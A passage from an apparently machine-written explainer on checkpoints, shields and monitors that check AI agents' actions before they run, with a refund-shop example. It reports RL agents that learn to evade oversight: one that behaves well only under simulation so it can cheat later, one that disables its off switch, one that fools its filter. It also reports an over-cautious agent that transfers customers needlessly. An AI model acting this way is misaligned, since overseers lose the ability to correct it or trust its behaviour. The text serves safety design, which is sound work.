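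Alshiekh and colleagues consider two positions for the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, in which case the agent's choice always runs and no score can go to the wrong action. Or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The agent then learns from the executed action as usual, but the trainer still has to decide how to score the original proposal:

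- The trainer can punish the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions.
- The trainer can give the proposal the reward that the executed action earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always turns them into safe ones.

Both options require the shield to stay on after training. An agent that learned to propose "delete" behind a checkpoint does no damage until the checkpoint fails or someone removes it.

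Evidence on whether penalties help is mixed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of shield on simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks and found that penalising the agent for each intervention improved training. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, agents that received penalties settled on a longer route than necessary. The only agent to find the best route received no penalties and could offer the shield three ranked choices at a time.

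The size of the penalty also matters. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none. Proportional penalties make sense for a steering angle, but "delete" and "archive" have no obvious distance between them, so the shop would have to choose a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, "delete" would score 0.8 and "archive" 1, which is enough of a difference for the agent to learn to propose "archive".

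A trainer can also avoid the problem by learning consistently from just one of the two actions, proposed or executed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trains the agent to imitate the safe actions that were executed, giving more weight to those that worked well. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the value of each proposed action, treating the filter as part of the agent's surroundings. It adds a penalty to distinguish between proposals that led to the same result. The values it learns are correct only for an agent that still has the filter.

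### Agents that learn to avoid the checkpoint

The choice between proposed and executed actions also affects whether an agent learns to avoid being checked. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and a robot that counts the shutdowns as part of its task will learn to stay inside. Similarly, a refund agent might learn to avoid customers whose refunds need approval, even if those customers are owed money.

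Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and a related method called Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward *r* plus the discounted value of what follows:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), the value of the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), the value of the action that actually runs next.

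When an operator overrides the next action, Sarsa includes the poor result in its estimate and learns to avoid situations where overrides happen. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will be free to choose the best action next time, so the override has no lasting effect on them. Orseau and Armstrong prove this and show that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. The altered version, Safe Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

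*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends these results to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including checkpoints that inspect the policy itself. It also covers evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. These methods make no assumptions about individual steps, so they adapt fully to the rule. An agent can adapt by steering towards situations with less oversight, or by changing its behaviour to pass the check.

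In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. It could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which always earned 1 point more. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the agent cheated in the simulation, the supervisor made it abort the real task, and the agent lost 3 points. They trained each type of agent 100 times, and every run of a given type ended with the same policy.

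| Learning algorithm | Task it chose | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat |
| Safe Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat |
| Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Cheats |

The Q-learning and Safe Sarsa agents kept trying to cheat and getting caught. The Sarsa agent avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation, where nobody stopped it from cheating. The agent trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation so that it could cheat outside it. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably the best of the four, despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed.

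The last agent also shows a limit of sandbox trials. An agent can exploit little in a trial of one refused refund, because the refund is already fixed. But if the shop decides how much freedom to give an agent by watching it in a sandbox, training on the overall results could teach the agent to behave well only in the sandbox.

Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In another test, an agent could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa agents left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Sarsa and evolution strategies agents disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If a Q-learning agent learns from the action it chose before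 the whisky changed it, the agent treats the whisky's effect as part of the world and learns not to drink.

A trainer who wants a Q-learning agent to ignore its checkpoint should train it on the executed action. If the trainer uses the proposed action instead, the agent will learn how the checkpoint responds and may learn to get around it. The proof for executed actions requires every action to run again and again in every situation. A checkpoint that always blocks "delete" doesn't meet that condition, so the agent's estimate of the value of "delete" never changes from its initial setting.

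These results don't settle what a language-model agent will do. Developers often train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which apply the score to the text the model wrote. That text contains the proposal, so these methods credit the proposal unless the developer intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods of this kind can easily be made to ignore interruptions. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, under a rule that favoured the actions the agent was least likely to choose. It earned less than the other four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left a full analysis to later work. They also cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter checking its actions.

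### What a checkpoint has to record

A trainer can choose among these methods only if the log keeps the proposed action and the executed action separate. The log also needs the checkpoint's verdict and the reason for it. For the shop, four entries might look like this:

| Proposed action | Executed action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $54.04 to the customer's card | The same | Allowed | Passed every rule |
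| Delete a duplicate record | Archive the record | Replaced | Nobody can undo a deletion |
| Refund $85 to a gift card | None | Refused | Gift-card refunds are not allowed |
| Refund $12 to a gift card | The same | Released at random, with a 10% chance | Gift-card refunds are not allowed |

Without the proposed action, the second entry looks as if the agent chose to archive the record, and the shop can't tell that the agent still proposes deletions. The entry looks like a successful deletion if it leaves out the executed action. The agent also needs to know during the run that its action was replaced, because if the tool returns only "done", the agent may tell the customer that the record no longer exists.

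Logging the checkpoint's verdict distinguishes a refused action from one that ran and failed. Both may otherwise appear in the log as incomplete tasks, but only the action that ran has an outcome. When the shop releases a refused action at random, the log should also include the probability of release. The shop can then count a refund released with a 10% chance as ten refusals when it estimates the checkpoint's error rate, even if it later changes the release probability to 5%.

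The recorded reason for a refusal helps the trainer judge whether the action was at fault. The trainer should penalise a refund refused because the amount was wrong, but not one refused because the checking service was down, since that would teach the agent to avoid a good action. The entry should also identify the version of the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that an agent can still learn behind a shield assumes that the shield always chooses replacements in the same way, so scores from before and after a rule change may not be comparable. If the shop later decides that its gift-card rule was a mistake, it can use the recorded reasons to find every refund the rule blocked, pay the customers it still owes, and remove the penalties from the training data.

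## How is a single action checked before it runs?

A log can distinguish proposed actions from executed ones only if the check happens between proposal and execution. The program must hold each call, decide whether to approve it, and then run exactly what it approved. If it doesn't hold the call, or runs something other than what it approved, even a correct decision about a refund may not control what happens.

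### One refund at the checkpoint

Suppose the refund agent proposes to take back Mei Davis's water bottle and credit $54.04 to her card. A complete checkpoint would handle the call in six steps:

1. The program intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's systems.
2. It resolves the arguments, so that "her card" becomes one payment method and "the bottle" becomes one item in one order.
3. It reads the current state, including whether the order has arrived and whether Davis has already returned something from it.
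4. It applies the check to the resolved call and that state.
5. It returns a verdict. It can allow the call, refuse it with a reason, ask the agent to revise it, or pass it to a person.
6. If it allowed the call, it executes the version it checked, with nothing changed.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle formally. The checkpoint suspends a call *t* in state *s* and computes Δ(*s*, *t*), the state the call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the system stays in *s* and the agent receives structured feedback. This version requires predicting what each call will do.

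Some tools use other verdicts. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a safety layer between agents and their tools that can allow a call, warn about it but still let it run, block it, or send it for review. AgentTrust can also suggest a safer command, such as one that lets only a file's owner change the file, instead of everyone. If AgentTrust crashes or can't reach the model it consults, it returns "review", because an outage would otherwise let every call through.

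The information in a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with four small open models whose proposed actions had become unsafe after a change they hadn't seen. When the only reason given was that the record's version had changed, and the refusal included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current record lowered this to 26.6%. Adding that a precondition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the precondition lowered it to 1.6%. The refund agent would probably learn more from "this order already has a return" than from "refund rejected".

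### Routes around the check

Security engineers have long used three criteria for a program that guards access to something. Every access must go through it, whatever it controls must not be able to modify it, and it must be simple enough to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these criteria to agents and argues that only checks outside the model can meet the first two. Summer Yue's prompt telling her email agent to wait for her approval therefore met neither.

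A check outside the model still covers only the routes that pass through it. If the refund agent can also run scripts that write to the payment database, a perfect check on the refund tool won't stop a bad payment. Designers can easily miss such routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, first claimed that the system checked all 123 paths from an agent to it, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43.

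When the software that runs an agent pauses one action for approval, it may still run other actions from the same step. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that this could happen in all five that can pause for approval. For example, an agent might propose a refund and an email announcing it in the same step. The framework holds the refund for approval but sends the email. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

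On LangGraph, one of the five, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. Live models triggered the problem in 215 of 1,200 test runs. It didn't appear on τ-bench's more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. Khan's fix is a separate program that holds every action until someone has decided. It added about a millisecond per change, and it works only if every action with an effect goes through it.

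### Approving one call and running another

An approval can be too vague to control the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), several products attach approval to a tool rather than to a literal command. In the shop, someone could approve the refund tool without specifying the amount or the card.

Even when an approval is for a specific action, the action that runs can be different. Software often saves a proposal while it waits for an answer, then rebuilds the call from stored data. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rebuilt call can have a different target even though the approval record is unchanged. The shop's log might still list a refund as approved after the refund's order number has changed.

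Zhu and colleagues accept two remedies. The program can check a call, keep a copy that nobody can alter, and run that copy, or it can check the final call in full and run it at once, so that nothing can intervene. They also built pairs of programs that inspected the same fields, and only one program in each pair was safe, which shows that inspecting the right fields is not enough. Five repairs to existing software blocked all 60 unauthorised effects the researchers tested.

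A tool call can change before it reaches the program that executes it, even if nobody interferes. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 47,828 commands that coding agents ran on Windows for six developers. Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0% of those that contained code, escape sequences or long text, for example by merging pairs of backslashes or cutting off the end of a long command. Of the commands whose backslashes it changed, 80.7% did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

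These changes also corrupt feedback. When Yang and colleagues had failures judged from the agent's record alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half. A trainer who relied on those judgements would penalise the model for correct commands. Their repair sends each command by a route that the faulty stage doesn't reinterpret, and rejects any command it can't deliver as written. On their benchmark, it recovered 79.2% of the failures in which the path had changed the command.

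A command can run exactly as approved and still do more than the approver expected. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) describes a developer who approves one command that commits changes to a code repository. The repository has a script, of a common kind, that first adds every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a file the developer had not meant to include. Wang also built an approval token tied to the command, the session and the agent, but it made a difference in only one run because the command matched its approval. A checkpoint would have to examine the command's effects to catch the extra file.

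### Changes between the check and the action

While the refund waits, Davis might phone the shop and have a member of staff refund her. The agent's tool call would then refund her a second time, even though it was correct when the program checked it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that 56 of 66 realistic agent tasks had a step that depended on whether something the agent had read earlier was still true. In one test, merging the reading and the action into a single tool cut the time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

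Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap by running 16 kinds of operation on a real database and forcing another change during the gap. A program that read the record, checked it and then wrote to it made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no check. When they made the check a condition inside the write command, so that the database tested it while making the change, the rate fell to zero. For a refund, the condition might be "only if this order has no earlier return".

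In further trials, where the other changes arrived at random times, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts because the gap between the check and the write was so short. A person's review makes that gap much longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of two requests that share a budget. Each passes a check when spending stands at 9 credits, and together they raise it to 11. If one of them waits for a person's approval, the program has to check the budget again when the answer arrives.

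A simpler safeguard blocks the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. In Zheng and colleagues' forced trials, this also prevented every unsafe write, but it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after the record changed, such as when an auditor had updated it. Testing the condition itself blocked none of these safe actions, but it let through all five hazards that the researchers had left out of the conditions, such as deleting a file that something else had just begun to use.

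The program should also record the version number itself rather than take it from the model's call. When the safeguard relied on the model's number, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because a wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version.

### Rules, tests and second opinions

Designers can base the check in step 4 on fixed rules, on tests against the real environment, or on a second model's judgement.

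| Kind of check | Example for a refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Refuse any refund above $500 | Misses cases that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Test against the environment | Look up the order and confirm that it arrived | Covers only what a program can look up or try out |
| Second model's judgement | Read the conversation and decide whether Davis confirmed | Can misread the conversation or be misled by it |

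Rules are fast and predictable. AgentTrust has 170 of them, and they gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang compiled. They were also correct on 96.7% of a separate set of 630 scenarios, but Yang had revised the rules by then, so this was not a test on unseen cases. AgentTrust can pass ambiguous cases to a language model.

Besides looking up a record, a test against the environment can run the action and inspect its effects before keeping them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command and records its effects. A language model then judges the command and the recorded effects, and the system keeps the resulting state only if the model allows it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a method that compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent. On 12 business tasks, the method accepted every correct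 execution and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault.

Either approach could catch the extra file in Wang's example, because it examines what the command did. But both have to hold back an action's effects until the check is finished, so they can't be used for an email that leaves the shop's systems as soon as the agent sends it.

A program can look up Davis's order but can't easily tell whether "fine, go ahead" confirmed the refund or answered something else. A second model can make that judgment, but *Ring-0 by Default* points out that it still reads the text of the action, which comes from the agent. *Shall We Approve?* tries to limit this problem by telling its judge to treat commands, files and outputs as evidence and ignore any instructions in them.

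### Checking commands and code edits

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well lightweight checks that don't use a second model can catch faulty actions. Althoubi set the correct result of each action before running anything. Every trial then ended in success, a visible failure the agent could respond to, or a silent failure.

For shell commands, which tell a computer to run programs, the benchmark has 1,986 valid examples taken from a public guide to 482 installed tools. Althoubi altered these to make 1,986 more with each of four errors, for 9,930 commands in all. The errors are a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option, and an invalid short option. The checker uses the shell to check the syntax, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the options with those in the tool's help text. If it can't extract any options from the help text,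 it lets the command through.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All checks, letting ambiguous options through | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks catch exactly half of the errors because the errors they look for make up two of the four equally large groups, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch half of a real agent's mistakes. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text.

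The ambiguous options have one dash followed by several letters, which can be either one option or several written together. Letting them through didn't cause any invalid commands to be missed in this test, but only because none of those commands contained an error of that form.

Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and warning about a suspicious option. A checkpoint built this way would block half of the invalid commands in the benchmark, instead of 95.8%. It would rarely block a valid command, although the program check can fail to recognize user-defined shortcuts and the syntax check rejects incomplete fragments. Checking a command takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the checker has read the tool's help text.

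Many of these commands would have failed with an error message anyway, so checking them first mainly saves a failed attempt. The case for checking first is stronger for code edits, which can go wrong without any error. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, expressed each in several formats, then changed the files before applying the edits, for example by adding a line above the target or altering the indentation.

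| How the edit identifies its target | Correct in an unchanged file | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong after the file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Similar text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Surrounding lines (a standard "diff") | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

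If an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52 and another program then adds a line at the top of the file, the edit will overwrite the wrong lines and report success. An edit that quotes the old text would fail visibly if that text were no longer there. Like the database condition in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this kind of edit tests the file at the moment of the change. The agent learns that its edit changed nothing, so its feedback is accurate even though the edit failed.

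Function names are also risky because some files have several functions with the same name. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even when the file had not changed. For edits that quote exact text, the program must refuse text that matches more than one place. When Althoubi let it use the first match instead, these edits were silently wrong in 2.0% of trials. Matching similar text was much riskier when one edit had several parts, and 39% of those edits were silently wrong.

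Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, refuses edits that quote too little text. It accepts a match that is exact or differs only in spacing, if the file contains only one. Otherwise it accepts a passage only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the next best by 0.20. In 8,320 trials, it made one silent error. But on single edits to changed files, it succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for the looser matching. An agent could reread the file and retry after a refusal, but the experiment did not measure how often that would work.

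The errors in both benchmarks were artificial. Althoubi also tested 42 commands and nine edits from a real Claude model, but all of them were valid, so they don't show how many real mistakes the checks would catch. Althoubi assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the checks, which test only whether the program can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is right. In the shop, a similar check could confirm that Davis's order and card exist, but it would pass a refund she wasn't owed.

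### A model that checks against policy

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a "decision gate" called JevAct, which is meant to catch this second kind of mistake. It checks proposed actions that would change data and, on some tasks, attempts to give up or to transfer the customer to a person. Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into code, a list of yes/no questions, and rules for combining the answers. When an agent proposes to cancel a flight, for example, the code works out how long ago the customer booked it, and a separate model, Kev-27B, judges whether the customer confirmed.

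Kev-27B gives a probability for each answer instead of writing an explanation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If JevAct flags a change, the agent sees the reasons and can revise its proposal twice, but the second revision runs without another check. An agent that keeps proposing a bad refund can therefore get it through on the third attempt. JevAct also discards flagged proposals, which keeps the conversation short but loses a record that a trainer would need.

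The researchers ran each task three times with JevAct and three times without it, using the same agent. The table shows how the share of tasks solved in all three runs changed.

| Tasks | Agents tested | Agents that improved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 8 | 8 | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 6 | 4 | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| Function calling, with no written policy | 9 | 9 | +0.1 to +9.6 |

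The function-calling agents became more consistent, but for five of the nine, the number of tasks solved at least once fell. In the telecom tasks, agents failed mainly by giving up too early. The largest gain there was for Claude Opus 4.6, from 39.5% to 80.7%. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 74.6% to 82.5%. These gains depended on GPT-4.1 playing the simulated customer. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the result changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

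On the airline tasks, the code improved results more than the model's judgement did. In a single run of each task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, 50% succeeded without JevAct, 57% with the judge's questions alone, 68% with the code alone, and 72% with both. Flagging every change once without checking it left the rate at 50%, so a second chance without useful feedback did not help GPT-4.1. For gpt-oss-120b, though, an automatic second look at every change helped as much as the full gate.

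The researchers also tested the judge on 260 proposed changes from the airline tasks. It caught 32 of the 101 wrong changes and wrongly flagged two of the 159 good ones. A smaller version did especially poorly on long inputs, catching two of 32 wrong changes, compared with 11 for Kev-27B.

A better judge would still have missed some of the rest. In 42 of the 101 wrong changes, the agent broke none of the conditions in the questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy rather than what the customer had asked for. The refund shop could miss an error in the same way if Davis asked to return her water bottle and the agent proposed returning a different item that was also eligible.

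## How can a whole plan be checked before its first step?

Suppose the refund agent is allowed to read order files, archive files, create download links and email customers, all of which it needs to do for ordinary work. If it archives a file of every customer's address, creates a link to the archive and emails the link to Davis, it leaks the whole list. A checkpoint that judges each call separately would allow every step, because each is permitted on its own.

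*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that approving every action in a sequence isn't the same as approving the sequence. It also describes a harder case, in which each complete run looks acceptable and the violation appears only when two runs are compared. Nine language models approved almost every action when they screened them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs.

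A checkpoint that records earlier calls could block the agent from emailing the link. But blocking an action partway through a task is sometimes too late. Suppose Davis wants to return the water bottle and a lamp from the same order. The shop accepts only one return per order, so if the agent files a return for the bottle alone, it can't file another for the lamp. The checkpoint correctly blocks the second return, but Davis has to keep the lamp. Checking the whole plan first would reveal the conflict while the agent could still put both items in one return.

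### Searching a plan for bad paths

A program can search a plan if someone writes it as *states* joined by *transitions*. A state is a point in the procedure. A transition is a step to another state, usually a tool call, with a condition that says when the agent may take it. A refund plan might have these states:

1. **Look up:** The agent fetches the order and goes to Check.
2. **Check:** If the order hasn't arrived or already has a return, the agent goes to Refuse. If the refund is under $20, it goes to Pay. Otherwise it goes to Ask.
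3. **Ask:** The agent asks the customer to confirm. It goes to Pay if the answer is yes and to Refuse if it is no.
4. **Pay:** The agent files the return and goes to Done.

The plan ends at Refuse or Done. The shop requires the customer to confirm before the agent pays. A verifier follows every path through the plan and finds one, from Look up to Check to Pay, that has no confirmation. It rejects the plan and reports that path. Testing the agent on Davis's $54.04 refund would not have revealed the fault, because her refund takes the other branch.

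Once the planner has removed the shortcut and the plan passes, the program around the agent still has to make sure the agent follows the plan, because the proof covers every path in the plan but no actions outside it.

### What Soteria proves

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does all of this for language-model agents. The model writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python, with named states, tool calls and if/else conditions. In the paper's main example, an airline agent looks up a reservation, checks whether the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it if so. The airline's policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, but the plan leaves this step out.

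Soteria expresses the policy as a formula over the run's tool calls:

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

In words, every cancellation *c* must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. Soteria then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to try to prove three properties of the plan:

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's *precondition*, such as a refund amount above zero.
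- The plan never gets stuck. The agent can reach every state, and at least one way out is always open.
- Every path obeys every policy rule.

The verifier can't try every possible price or date, so it reasons about all of them at once. For each state *s*, it builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. The formula combines the conditions on the branches leading to *s* with each tool's *postcondition*, which is what the tool guarantees about its result. To show that a call with precondition *P* is safe under a branch condition *g*, Dafny must prove that

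Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*

To check the policy rules, the verifier adds a log of tool calls that exists only inside the proof. At the end of each path, it tests whether the log satisfies the formula. In the example, one path ends with a cancellation in the log and no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the planner the rule that the plan broke, and the planner tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

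Soteria also tracks which tool results each value came from, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the order rather than be made up by the model. Such a rule doesn't check the arithmetic, so if the plan added $100 to the price on the order, the result would still count as coming from the order.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. The planner can use a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's stated guarantees without rechecking its steps. When GPT-5.4-mini was the planner, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 passed without them.

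A plan can pass all of these checks and still be useless. For example, a plan that looks up every order and then refuses every refund never breaks a rule or gets stuck.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Soteria can enforce a plan in two ways. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan's current state allows. If it tries to cancel a reservation when the plan's next step is to check whether any flights have already been flown, Soteria blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions. The agent can then make the missing check and continue. This mode accepts only fully verified plans.

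Strict mode can also block harmless calls. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, the plan may have no step for the second request. Soteria's looser mode shows the agent the remaining steps as a flowchart but lets it call other tools. A program called SpecMonitor adds each proposed call to the log of calls already run, and blocks the call if the resulting log would break a rule. The extra lookup breaks no rule, so it goes through.

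When SpecMonitor blocks a call, the agent sees the reason and the plan's remaining steps. An ordinary checkpoint gives only the reason, so the agent has to find another way to proceed by itself. SpecMonitor also compensates for incomplete proofs. If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproven.

### How well it works

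He and colleagues tested the looser mode on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files and other software. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail, a language model that judged each call, and two systems that checked calls against rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

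| Tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, best alternative | GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, best alternative | Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | 20.2 | 35.1 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | 2.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

Agents using Soteria broke no rules in the tests. But SpecMonitor enforces the same 98 rules the researchers used to count violations, so this result shows that the blocking works, not that the rules are right. The success measure also gives no credit for tasks completed with a violation. If those tasks count, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks with no guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria.

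Verifying the plan contributed little by itself, because the agent was still free to ignore it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan succeeded 44% of the time and committed 13 rule violations. Verification changed this to 46% and 10 violations, and sub-plans changed it to 50% and 12 violations. Adding SpecMonitor raised success to 60% and eliminated the violations. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern, with success rates of 32%, 32%, 38% and 62% in the same order.

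He and colleagues didn't test SpecMonitor without a plan, so the plan's share of the final gain is unclear. The plan does seem to help agents that are too cautious. In the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 with no guardrail often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it ran with Soteria.

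The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8%. AgentSpec, one of the rule-based systems, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Rules that stopping can enforce

Even a perfect checkpoint can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. If a run σ breaks such a rule, there is some step *i* by which the damage is final:

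every possible continuation of the first *i* steps of σ also breaks the rule.

"Never send a refund before approval" is a safety property. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it, "not approved" and "approved", and it stops the agent if the agent tries to send a refund while the state is "not approved". Once an unapproved refund has gone out, no later action can make the run comply, so there is an exact point at which the monitor must act.

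"Every customer is eventually answered" has no such moment. If the agent hasn't answered Davis after 50 steps, it could still answer her at step 51, and the same is true at every later step. The monitor never has grounds to stop the agent, and stopping it would guarantee that Davis gets no answer.

A deadline only partly solves this. With "answer within 24 hours", a monitor can detect when the agent has missed the deadline, but it can't prevent that by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. A monitor can enforce "answer within 50 steps" by halting the agent before step 51. The agent then never breaks the rule, but Davis still has no answer.

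Stopping also can't enforce rules about how runs compare with each other. Suppose the agent must not reveal which customers the shop suspects of fraud. Asking for extra identification is harmless in any one conversation, but if the agent asks only suspected customers, anyone who compares conversations can tell whom the shop suspects. This resembles the failures in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, which proves that a monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect any of them without also flagging runs that comply. Soteria has the same limitation because each of its rules concerns a single run.

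### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress and insert actions as well as stop the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The monitor can hold back an action, report to the agent that it succeeded, and run it once the whole sequence is acceptable.

Suppose every refund needs a matching ledger entry, and the agent always pays first. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, because the entry may be the next step. A monitor that can delay actions holds the refund until the agent proposes the entry, then runs both, so the refund isn't paid if the entry never comes.

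Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for *renewal properties*, provided that the monitor can evaluate them and that doing nothing is acceptable. A renewal property is a rule under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. The ledger rule qualifies because each new entry settles the account.

"Every customer is eventually answered" qualifies only if the agent handles one customer at a time. In a busy shop, a second customer may write before the agent answers the first, and a third before it answers the second. Everyone eventually gets an answer, but there is never a moment when nobody is waiting, so a monitor that waits for that moment would hold back every reply. Ligatti and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a monitor can't ensure that a program eventually closes every resource it opens.

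The monitor could send a stock reply. But it can't detect whether the agent was about to send a real one, so it would sometimes alter a run that was already fine. Ligatti and colleagues' definition of enforcement doesn't allow this, although a shop might accept it.

A monitor also can't hold back an action if the plan needs an outside response to it. Davis can't reply to an email that the monitor only pretends to have sent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) therefore separates actions that a monitor can both block and insert from those it can only block, only insert or only observe. The shop's monitor might be able to block an email from the agent, but it can only observe a message from Davis.

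Holding actions back also corrupts feedback, because the agent receives a success message for a refund that hasn't happened yet.

A plan verifier can require later steps without this deception. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to programs that prove facts about another program before it runs, because they can examine all of its possible runs. Soteria's plans contain no loops, so every path ends, and "eventually" means "before the end". One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. A check before the write can't ensure that the agent will read the file afterward, but Soteria can reject a plan if any path omits that step.

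In the same way, the shop could require every path to end with a reply to Davis. This guarantees a reply only if the agent follows the plan to its end. In the looser mode, SpecMonitor checks for missing steps when the task finishes. It can detect a missing reply to Davis but can't send one.

### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

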